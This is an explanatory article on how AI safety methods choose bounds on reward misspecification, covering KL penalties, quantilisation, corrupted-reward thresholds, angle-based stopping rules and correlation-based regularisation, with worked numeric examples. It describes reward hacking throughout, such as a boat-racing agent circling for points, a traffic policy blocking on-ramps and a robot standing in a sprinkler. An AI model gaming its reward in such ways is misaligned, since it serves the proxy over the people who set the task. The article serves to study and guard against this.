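# How AI safety methods set their assumed bounds on reward misspecification

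## Why safety methods need a bound on reward error

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the objective an AI system's designers intend and the one they train it on. It arises mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the actions with higher rewards. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so the reward only approximates what they want, and training on it can produce behaviour that scores well but serves them badly, usually called reward hacking. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, cite a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race.

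Many AI safety methods depend on a number fixed before training, called a misspecification bound. It may limit how far the supplied reward can be from the intended one, or how far training may move the system from behaviour that people already trust. The protection fails if the bound is too generous, and the system learns little if it is too strict. The mathematics that uses the bound is usually careful, but the sources of its value range from a statistical estimate to a setting copied from earlier work.

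### The basic quantities

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available in each situation, or state. For example, an assistant might choose among three answers to a question, A, B and C, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. This is its reference policy, the starting or trusted behaviour against which later changes are measured. A reward model gives the answers scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, which are the proxy reward. The true reward, which captures what the designers want, might be 0.4, 0.6 and 0, because C is a fluent falsehood that the reward model overrates. The return of a policy is the reward it earns on average. The reference policy has a return of 0.48 on the proxy and 0.43 on the true reward, while a policy that always answers C has a return of 1.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. Developers see only the proxy figures during training because they have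 no access to the true reward, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

Most tasks take more than one step, so the return depends on where the actions lead. The occupancy measure describes how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. For example, suppose a cleaning robot starts in the kitchen and never returns after leaving for the hall, and each step counts for 99% as much as the one before. If the robot leaves with probability 1% at each step, the kitchen makes up about 50% of its occupancy measure. If that probability rises to 5%, the kitchen's share drops to 17%, even though the robot's choice at each step is much the same.

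Given the occupancy measure, the return under any reward is a weighted sum: each share times the reward there. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this sum as a product of two vectors, which lets them express the error of a proxy as an angle. (They leave the shares unscaled; the percentages above follow the other common convention, in which the shares add up to one.)

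Two divergences measure how far a policy *p* has moved from a reference *q*. KL divergence is the average of ln(*p*/*q*) over the actions that *p* takes, and chi-squared divergence is the average of *p*/*q* − 1 over the same actions. For the policy that always answers C, the ratio *p*/*q* is 1/0.05 = 20, so the KL divergence is ln 20, about 3.0 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is 19. If the reference policy gave answer C only once in a thousand times, the KL divergence would be 6.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence would be 999. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this faster growth an advantage of chi-squared divergence, because reward hacking tends to consist of actions the reference policy almost never takes.

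Either divergence can compare action probabilities or whole occupancy measures. The two comparisons coincide for an assistant that answers one question, but they differ for the robot. Its action probabilities in the kitchen have shifted by only 0.04 nats, while where it spends its time has changed completely. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action probabilities alone cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement in true reward.

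### What happens without a bound

If the designers know only that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and nothing about how the proxy relates to them, they can't guarantee that any policy beats another. For any two different policies for the three answers, some possible true reward makes the first policy better. Replacing each value r in that reward with 1 − r gives another possible reward, under which the second policy is better by the same amount. Always answering C could forfeit the full 1.0. Answering at random limits the worst loss to two thirds, but only by spreading the risk across the answers, without using the proxy scores.

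Everitt and colleagues use the same reversal to prove the general version in terms of regret, the true reward that a policy gives up relative to the best one. If every true reward and every corruption of it is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst policy's worst-case regret.

Suppose that the proxy is off by at most *c* on each answer. One answer is then certain to be better than another if its score is more than 2*c* higher. If *c* is below 0.1, the whole ranking is certain. At 0.15, C is certainly best, but A and B might change places. At 0.25, it is only certain that C beats A, and at 0.3 or above, no comparison is certain. The scores are the same in all these cases, so they can't be used to determine *c*. In the example, the proxy is off by 1.0 on answer C. A designer who assumed a bound of 0.15 would correctly deduce from it that C is the best answer, even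 though C is actually the worst.

Everitt and colleagues restore guarantees with a different kind of limit on reward error. They assume that designers have verified the reward in some safe states, and that at most *q* of the remaining states have a corrupt reward. Every positive result in their paper depends on this assumption, but it is not enough by itself, because an agent with careful probabilistic beliefs about the corruption can still come close to the maximum regret.

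Designers cannot avoid the problem by finding a proxy that is safe to optimise without limit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, over a rich enough set of policies, the only non-trivial unhackable proxy is one equivalent to the true reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study very capable agents with a fixed objective that rewards only outcomes. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires constraining the agents' capability, and the right level of constraint also yields valuable outcomes, but designers still have to find that level.

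### Three objects to bound

The most direct choice is to bound the reward error, as *c* does above. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) uses a bound of this kind, ζ, which caps the gap between the true reward and some reward function the learner can represent, across all situations and actions. A uniform cap is convenient in proofs but often false. Everitt and colleagues point out that all of their motivating examples violate it, and Laidlaw and colleagues found realistic proxies that differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. These violations explain the interest in using angles and correlations instead.

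A method can also leave the reward error unmeasured and limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. The reasoning is that people built or checked the proxy reward on the reference policy's behaviour, so it should stay accurate for similar behaviour. This is the standard approach for language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the expected proxy reward minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is often the model after supervised training on example answers.

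Finally, the bound can limit the set of environments or data distributions that a method guards against. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) surveys problems in which the planner maximizes the worst-case return over a set of possible transition probabilities or rewards. The bound is the radius of that set.

### Limits and penalties

A designer can limit how far a policy moves by setting a KL budget, which means maximising the proxy reward subject to a KL divergence of at most ε. Alternatively, the designer can subtract the KL divergence times a coefficient from the proxy reward and maximise the result. Lagrange multipliers connect the two methods. To solve a constrained problem, one subtracts the constrained quantity times a multiplier from the objective, then adjusts the multiplier until the constraint just holds. The KL coefficient is that multiplier, and it sets how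 much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence.

To compute the penalised optimum for the three answers, we multiply each answer's reference probability by the exponential of (proxy score ÷ coefficient), then rescale the results to add up to one.

| KL coefficient | Share of answer C | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | 5% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
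| 0.5 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 89% | 2.37 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

A designer who picks a coefficient of 0.2 therefore implicitly sets a limit of 0.68 nats. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves this correspondence in both directions for a KL divergence from a target distribution of opinions. Every positive limit tight enough to constrain the policy has a matching coefficient, and every coefficient gives the best policy for a limit equal to the divergence that policy reaches. *ARES* (2025) uses the same duality to treat a language model's KL penalty as a budget. A limit has no effect if it is too loose. In the example, optimizing the proxy never moves the policy more than 3.0 nats, so a limit of 5 nats would not constrain it.

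The limit that a coefficient corresponds to depends on the rewards. Doubling all the proxy scores while keeping the coefficient at 0.2 moves the policy 2.37 nats instead of 0.68. The same coefficient can therefore correspond to a different limit when it is copied from one project to another.

Researchers had this difficulty with single training updates, where the reference is the policy just before the update. According to *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the coefficient derived from theory would make the steps very small, so the method uses a hard limit instead. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) adds that one coefficient rarely suits different problems, or even a single problem from start to finish. *Trust-PCL* (2017) starts from the desired limit and searches for the coefficient that produces it. These equivalences concern the exact optimum. A real training run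 may stop somewhere else, so developers have to measure the KL divergence it reached.

A KL coefficient also implies a bound on reward error, though the people who set it usually don't state that bound. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) prove that optimising with the KL penalty is the same as optimising for the worst case over a specific set of altered rewards. With the coefficient at 0.2, the worst reward in the set gives all three answers a value of 0.57, which lowers C from 1.0, lowers B slightly and raises A. The policy is therefore guaranteed a return of 0.57 if the true reward is in the set. In the example it is not, because C is worth 0 and neither of the other rewards has risen to compensate, and the policy earns 0.29.

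### Four origins of a value

An *assumed* value is a premise of the argument. The ζ above is an example. The theorem holds if ζ is large enough, but it provides no way to check whether ζ is large enough.

A *default* is a value that people take from earlier work or software, and they may not know how it was chosen. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) criticizes experiments with CQL, a method for learning from logged data alone, for building on algorithms whose settings were already tuned to the test environments. The supposedly offline method had therefore benefited from online trials.

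A *tuned* value is the one that scored best among several candidates, so the choice depends on the signal used to score them. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) chose a KL coefficient that preserved the helpfulness reward and kept the randomness of the model's answers roughly constant, but neither quantity measures how wrong the reward is. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) describes cross-validation as a common way to choose the radius of an uncertainty set, which means fitting on most of the data and keeping the radius with the lowest risk on the rest. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) finds a stopping point by training with no KL penalty and plotting the scores against a gold reward model, a stronger model that stands in for the true reward.

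An *estimated* value comes with a stated confidence. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) aims for the smallest radius whose set contains the true data distribution with a confidence fixed beforehand. This estimate still depends on an assumed class of distributions. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) comes close to this standard. It selects a radius at which the promised worst-case cost holds on at least 90% of validation batches, by design without considering which radius gives the lowest average loss. However, the 90% describes only those batches and is not a confidence level for new data.

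### Tuning on the true reward

In a simulator, or with a gold reward model, researchers can use the true reward to tune a bound. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in five test environments. They trained policies with a range of penalty coefficients and reported, for each type of penalty, the coefficient whose policy earned the most true reward. In the language-model environment, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16, and the policy trained with the best chi-squared coefficient scored 16.94.

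This is good evidence that a useful coefficient exists, but it gives little help to a developer who has to find one without access to the true reward. The same comparison includes a policy trained directly on the true reward, which Laidlaw and colleagues label "impossible in practice". Choosing the coefficient by true reward requires the same kind of access, though less of it. A developer who can obtain some true-reward labels before deployment may use them to estimate a bound, but then needs to state the number of labels and the resulting confidence.

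The same argument has come up in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from logged data without acting. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes existing selection methods for running every candidate policy in the real environment, which defeats the purpose of learning offline. It also reports that, with care, candidates can be ranked reliably from the logs alone. That result applies only partly to misspecified rewards, because the paper's logs record the true reward, whereas a developer with a flawed proxy has logs of the proxy.

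*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is more pessimistic about choosing how closely a new policy should follow the original one. It argues that this setting "cannot realistically be tuned" because tuning would require knowing when the evaluation is no longer trustworthy, and it proposes letting the user choose the value while the system runs. The same problem arises with a misspecified reward. In the table above, the proxy return rises each time the KL coefficient falls, so a developer who tuned the coefficient on the proxy would set it to zero.

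## Bounds on the size, cost or frequency of reward errors

### A largest error at every step

The simplest misspecification bound is a single number, ε, that caps the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward at every step. For rewards between 0 and 1, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) prove in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that an agent that perfectly maximises such a proxy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in discounted true reward. The discount factor, γ, is the weight of each step relative to the one before.

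With a discount factor of γ, an error of ε at every step adds up to ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ). The proxy can underestimate the best policy's return by that amount and overestimate a worse policy's return by the same amount, so the agent may choose a policy whose true return is lower by as much as 2ε/(1−γ). If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The agent then loses at most 2 if ε is 0.01 and at most 20 if ε is 0.1. If ε is 0.5, the bound is 100, which every policy meets.

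The limit cannot be tightened. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 1 and 1 − 2ε, and the proxy gives both 1 − ε. The agent can't tell them apart and may take the worse one at every step, losing 2ε each time. Random errors are less harmful, but Tětek and colleagues construct a case in which errors of random sign still cause a quarter of the maximum loss on average.

The limit also holds for an agent that can rewrite its own policy, provided it optimises perfectly. If its choices can be slightly suboptimal, the worst-case loss grows exponentially over time. With γ at 0.99 and an initial shortfall of 0.01, the loss could reach its maximum of 100 after about 920 steps.

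The value of ε is assumed, and it would be hard to estimate because it is the largest error over all possible histories, which a sample can easily miss. According to Everitt and colleagues, circling in the boat race scored about 20% more than a winning run, although its true reward was zero. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, ε would have to be close to 1, well above the value at which the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

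### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor's method of quantilisation (2016) needs a limit only on the average cost of trusted behaviour. The designer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The quantiliser ranks the actions by proxy reward and keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability. It then picks one of the actions it kept at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With *q* at 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

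This procedure makes each action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. Now let the cost of an action be any harm that the proxy leaves out, as long as it is never negative. If the expected cost of the base distribution is at most *c*, the expected cost of the quantiliser is at most *c*/*q*. At *q* = 0.01 the factor is 100, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained when it announced the work in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). (Best-of-N sampling obeys a similar limit, with N in place of 1/*q*.)

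Suppose one in 10,000 of a person's actions in some job causes an accident with a cost of 1, so *c* is 0.0001. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 then has an expected cost of at most 0.01 per action, or at most one accident per 100 actions on average. A designer can also start from a tolerated cost *t* and set *q* = *c*/*t*, so tolerating a cost of 0.005 gives *q* = 0.02. If the real *c* is ten times the assumed one, the expected cost may be ten times what the designer meant to tolerate.

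In the earlier example, the assistant's reference policy gives answer C 5% of the time, and the proxy overrates C by 1.0, so *c* is 0.05.

| *q* | Share of answer C | Proxy return | Expected cost | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 5% | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

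The true return is at least the proxy return minus *c*/*q*. A designer who knows that *c* is 0.05 can maximise this lower bound without seeing the true reward, and finds the best setting, *q* = 0.3. If the designer wrongly believes that *c* is 0.01, the same procedure gives *q* = 0.05 and an assistant that always answers C.

Quantilising did better here than the KL penalty, which lowered the true return at every coefficient in the earlier table. The KL penalty raises the probability of C by a larger factor than that of B because C has the higher score, whereas a quantiliser with *q* = 0.3 raises both probabilities by the same factor.

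According to Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, quantilisation gives the best guarantee if there is a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action, a condition that the simple formula omits. Carey splits the true reward into the proxy and an unstated remainder, and treats *c* as a measure of how well human demonstrations convey that remainder. This makes *c* a net average. If the proxy underrates most actions by up to *u*, those hidden gains can offset very large hidden losses among the top-ranked actions and leave the average unchanged. The guaranteed return falls by a further *u*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With *q* at 0.01 and *u* at 0.1, that is 9.9, which makes the guarantee worthless if returns run from 0 to 1. With no limit on underrating, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

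MIRI also reports a weakness when decisions are repeated. An agent that quantilises two decisions separately at *q* = 0.01 can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely. This doesn't matter if the costs of the decisions add up, but they often interact. For example, a single transfer from a bank account may be ordinary, while a thousand in a row empty it. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step problems with an efficient algorithm, but it needs a similar assumption that costs are independent.

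### Where the cost limit could come from

Taylor's theorem takes *c* as given, so the original method assumes its value. The fraction *q* is either derived from *c* or chosen directly.

Carey chose *q* directly, testing several values between 0.5 and 0.01 in three simulated tasks. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a conventional reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers earned more true reward than the conventional learners in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory had favoured a pinball task, the only one of the three where the guarantee applied. A developer who copied *q* = 0.01 would be using a value tuned on the true reward of a different problem.

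People can estimate *c* if they can recognise the cost when they see it. To conclude with 95% confidence that accidents occur in at most one in 10,000 base actions, they would need about 30,000 independent samples from the base distribution with no accidents. The estimate would carry over to the new policy only because quantilisation limits how much more likely any action becomes. Ordinary training has no such limit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that language models scored well on the observed reward and poorly on hidden safety objectives before any training on the tasks, and that reinforcement learning then widened the gap.

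*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* argues against choosing *q* from a tolerated cost, because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost to tolerate. It proposes bounding the error of the learned objective instead. Developers would hold back some labelled examples, measure the model's average error on them, and apply a concentration inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. This gives a bound on the error under base behaviour that holds with a stated probability, and dividing it by *q* gives a bound on the error after optimisation. The best policy under these bounds is often a quantiliser, and always is when the bound is on the average distance between the estimated and true values.

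This would turn *q* into an estimated value, but so far it is only a proposal. The essay's toy examples use an invented bound more than ten times the actual error. A gap of that size is realistic, since the essay cites a theoretical bound of about 16% for an image classifier with an estimated error of 1.8%. For a fixed tolerance, *q* is proportional to *c*, so a cost bound nine times too high would make *q* nine times larger than necessary and bring the system closer to plain imitation.

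### A limit on corrupted states

Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states but allow the error in each one to be as large as possible. From here on, *m* denotes this limit, because *q* now denotes the quantiliser's fraction. Without the limit, a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower would have no more reason to trust the reward for baking cakes than the reward for being in the shower.

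Their version of quantilisation uses a reward threshold δ. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The analysis assumes that the agent can reach and remain in any state. It also assumes that high rewards are common, meaning that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a reward below δ. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states therefore pass the threshold. At most *m* of these are corrupt and worth nothing, and the rest are worth at least δ.

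A higher threshold raises the reward in the uncorrupted states that meet it but leaves fewer of them, so the agent is more likely to choose a corrupt state. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(*m*/*n*), where *m* is the maximum number of corrupt states and *n* is the total number of states. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, δ is about 0.97 and the agent loses at most about 0.06 of reward per step. Under the same assumptions, an agent that simply maximises the observed reward can lose nearly all of the true reward.

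Underestimating *m* quickly weakens this protection. If the designer sets δ for 0.1% of states being corrupt and the real share is 1%, the upper bound on loss rises to 0.34, compared with 0.19 if δ were set correctly. If the real share is above about 3.2%, every state that passes the threshold could be corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues tested three thresholds on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The formula gives δ = 0.8. These are the average true rewards over 100 runs:

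| Goal tiles | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Q-learning (a standard method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.009 |

All three thresholds outperformed Q-learning, which spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The formula's threshold performed best of the three only with four goals and worst with one or two, although results varied widely between runs. Most tiles on the grid give a reward of only 0.1, so the assumption that high rewards are common does not hold there.

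The count *m* is assumed, and so is δ, because it is calculated from *m*. Everitt and colleagues ask when a "parameter free" agent could adapt δ as it interacts with its environment. Such an agent would need evidence about corruption that the observed rewards alone don't provide. They suggest this could come from feedback that lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in another state, for instance through human evaluations or stories. If the agent can view each state's reward from more than 2*m* states, a majority vote always identifies the true reward. With three corrupt states, that takes seven views. The agent still needs to know *m* to tell when it has enough views.

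### Two penalties set by hand

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that is uncertain about how its world works, including which rewards will follow its actions. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world-models and updates these probabilities as it observes more. It then selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them.

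Suppose three models have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. An untried action would earn 0.9 according to the first, 0.8 according to the second and 0 according to the third, while a familiar action earns 0.6 in all of them. With β at 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the untried action, but with β at 0.97, it must also consider the third and takes the familiar action.

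The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. It does so when a randomly drawn world model and mentor model predict that the mentor would do sufficiently better than the agent's own worst case. Over time the agent consults the mentor less, and its performance at least approaches the mentor's.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, for a suitable set of models, some value of β makes it very likely that the agent never causes a given kind of event for the first time, even if the designers can't describe the event. But the theorem doesn't cover kinds of harm that have happened before, so a familiar form of reward hacking could continue.

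β is an assumed value, although it resembles a confidence level. The 95% is a share of the agent's own belief, which depends on its starting probabilities and on the true environment being among its models. The paper uses 0.95 only to illustrate the definition. Setting β as high as possible may do more harm than good, as extreme pessimism did in a 2003 experiment by Gaskett that Cohen and Hutter cite. Exact calculation is also intractable in general, so practical systems use cruder measures of uncertainty, such as disagreement between reward models.

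*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) presents attainable utility preservation, a method that limits the damage a wrong reward can do before anyone corrects it. A factory robot with a flawed reward might break expensive equipment, and fixing the reward afterwards would not repair the equipment. The method therefore rewards the agent for its task and subtracts a penalty for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. A weight determines how much the penalty counts.

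For example, suppose a robot earns 1.0 by taking a shortcut that breaks a machine, or 0.9 by going around it. Breaking the machine changes the robot's ability to pursue the other goals by 0.5, and the detour changes it by 0.02. The robot takes the shortcut if the penalty weight is 0.1 and the detour if it is 1. At a weight of 50, the penalty for the detour exceeds its reward, so the robot does better by staying still.

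Turner found that the method produces cautious but effective behaviour even when the other goals are randomly generated, so designers don't need to know the true reward to use it. But because random goals carry no information about the true reward, designers could not convert an estimate of reward error directly into a weight. They have to tune the weight instead, which requires people to notice the side effects that the proxy ignores. Turner also recasts the problem as a game in which a human reveals the objective only after the AI has started to act, and the AI maximises its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. Designers then have to decide which objectives are plausible.

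## Bounds on the angle or correlation between proxy and true reward

A designer can also judge which objectives are plausible by how closely their direction matches the proxy's, measured as an angle or a correlation. Doubling every true reward changes neither measure, and it doesn't change which policy is best. It does change the distance between the true reward and the proxy, so a cap on the size of the error would count this harmless difference as error.

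### An angle and a stopping rule

Karwowski and colleagues represent occupancy measures and rewards as vectors. Some differences between reward vectors do not affect how policies compare. For example, adding 1 to every reward raises all returns equally. The projected angle, θ, is the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors after removing the parts that do not affect how policies compare. It is 0° exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

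If training follows the steepest path, the occupancy measure first moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the return under any true reward less than 90° from the proxy. Eventually it reaches a limit, such as an action whose probability has fallen to zero, and has to turn and move along that limit. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy return rises more slowly and the true return may start to fall. This is why over-optimisation often begins only partway through training.

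The same picture gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the next training step points at an angle φ from the proxy. The true reward may lie up to θ from the proxy on the opposite side, so the step may be as much as φ + θ from the true reward. It cannot lower the true return as long as φ + θ is at most 90°, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. Developers can calculate cos φ without knowing the true reward, because it is the proxy gain divided by the distance the occupancy measure moved and by the length of the projected proxy vector. They should therefore stop once

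proxy gain ÷ change in occupancy < sin θ × length of the projected proxy.

If the projected proxy has a length of 1, the threshold is 0.17 for θ = 10° and 0.5 for θ = 30°. A step that raises the proxy return by 0.3 per unit of occupancy change is about 73° from the proxy. If the true reward is within 10° of the proxy, the step is at most 83° from the true reward and raises the true return by at least 0.13 per unit, so training should continue. If the true reward could be 30° from the proxy, the step might be 103° from the true reward and lower the true return by 0.22 per unit, so training should stop.

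On the steepest path, the proxy gain per unit never increases from one step to the next. The first step that fails the test therefore also marks the point on the path with the best worst-case return. (The printed pseudocode appears to reverse the inequality, so an implementer should follow the formal statement, Corollary 1.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments, including grids, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, took one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. Across 30,400 data points, optimising the proxy eventually lowered the true return in 19.3% of cases, but never did so with the stopping rule.

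The rule also gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. It stops optimization as soon as the return could fall under any reward function within the angle, even if it would still rise under nearly all the others. In about four fifths of cases, the true return would never have declined even without early stopping.

These tests used the actual angle, which the researchers could calculate because they had generated both rewards. For real use, they describe θ as a measure of how accurate the designers think the proxy is. θ is then an assumed value, unless the designers can check the proxy against something like expert judgement. Setting θ too large only makes training stop too soon, but setting it too small removes the guarantee, and in the worst case the true return falls as far as it would have without the rule.

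### Correlation under the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is a positive number *r*, measured only over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They reason that designers have typical behaviour in mind when they write a reward. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But in a traffic simulation, a policy trained to raise average speed used self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway clear and left other drivers stuck.

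In the example of the assistant with three answers, the correlation between proxy and true reward depends heavily on the reference policy. The assistant gives the overrated answer C 5% of the time, which makes the correlation −0.23, so the proxy doesn't qualify. If it instead gave answers A, B and C with probabilities of 70%, 29.9% and 0.1%, the correlation would be 0.94. The projected angle weights every answer equally, so it is 142° in both cases, which is too large for the stopping rule to certify any step.

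A high correlation is no protection by itself, since always answering C is as bad as before. The protection comes from combining the correlation with a limit on how far the policy moves. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy:

true gain ÷ σ(true) ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain ÷ σ(proxy) − √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²].

Here σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The proof rescales both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Subtracting *r* times the true reward from the proxy then leaves an error with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). If a policy's divergence from the reference is χ², the mean of this error can rise by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond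 that amount must come from a gain in true reward.

The policy that always answers C has a proxy gain of 5.8 standard deviations when the reference policy answers C once in a thousand times. The chi-squared divergence is 999, so the possible error is 0.335 × 31.6, or 10.6. The theorem then guarantees only that the true return falls by no more than 5.1 standard deviations. It actually falls by 5.0, close to the bound.

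Removing the constants from the bound gives a training objective, which is to maximise the proxy return minus σ√(1 − *r*²) times √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. Laidlaw and colleagues call this method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, or ORPO. A policy with a positive bound is certain to beat the reference policy if *r* is correct and the policy only does things that the reference policy sometimes does.

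For every *r* between 0 and 1, the paper constructs an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. The guaranteed gain is at most 0.63 standard deviations per unit of √χ² when *r* is 0.9, and 0.15 when *r* is 0.3.

### Penalties on occupancy and on actions

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in the traffic simulation, a language model, and three other environments. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause. In a simulation of diabetes patients, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

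The table gives the median true reward over five training runs for the four environments other than the language model. Each penalty uses the coefficient that earned the most true reward. The occupancy penalties cover states and actions together.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action penalty, chi-squared | Occupancy penalty, chi-squared | Occupancy penalty, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
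| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −1.25 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −11.73 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −48.9 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 6.86 |

Policies trained without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy in every environment. Penalising actions prevented most of the damage, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations it did not improve on the reference policy, even with the best coefficient. As with the cleaning robot, small changes in actions can add up. For example, giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes patients far outside the healthy range.

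The choice of divergence mattered less. Chi-squared did better than KL in all four rows, though the difference was large only in the tomato grid. For the language model, the best KL penalty scored 16.81 and chi-squared scored 16.94. When the penalty compared only the states visited, KL did slightly better in the pandemic simulation.

### The worst reward with a given correlation

If each state-action pair counts in proportion to how often the reference policy visits it, the correlation *r* is the cosine of the angle θ between the rescaled proxy and true reward vectors. A correlation of 0.94 corresponds to an angle of about 20°, and the factor √(1 − *r*²) in ORPO's penalty is sin θ. The bound in Theorem 5.1 is positive exactly when the proxy gain per unit of √χ² exceeds sin θ. This condition is the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues with distance measured differently.

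*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses this geometry to find the policy that does best in the worst case over all rewards that have correlation *r* with the proxy. It fixes the mean and standard deviation of these rewards under the reference policy, but this doesn't affect which policy is best.

Their objective follows from splitting a policy's departure from the reference policy into two parts. The part along the proxy, *x*, is the rescaled proxy gain. The sideways part, *y*, makes up the rest, so *x*² + *y*² = χ². Every reward in the set has a component of *r* along the proxy and a component of √(1 − *r*²) in some other direction. In the worst case, that second component points directly against the policy's sideways movement, so the policy gains

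*rx* − √(1 − *r*²) × *y*.

Dividing by *r* gives the proxy gain minus a penalty on *y* with weight √(1 − *r*²)/*r*, which equals tan θ. Karwowski and colleagues had already derived this weight for the policy with the best worst-case performance over all rewards within an angle θ of the proxy. The table compares this weight with ORPO's, leaving out the proxy's standard deviation.

| *r* | Angle | ORPO weight, √(1 − *r*²) | Max-min weight, √(1 − *r*²)/*r* |
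|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 0.95 | 3.18 |

ORPO applies its weight to the whole distance moved, √χ², while the max-min method applies its weight only to the sideways part. For any given *r*, both methods certify the same policies as improvements but may rank different ones best. The choice of *r* affects the max-min method more. When *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the max-min weight rises more than sixfold, while ORPO's roughly doubles.

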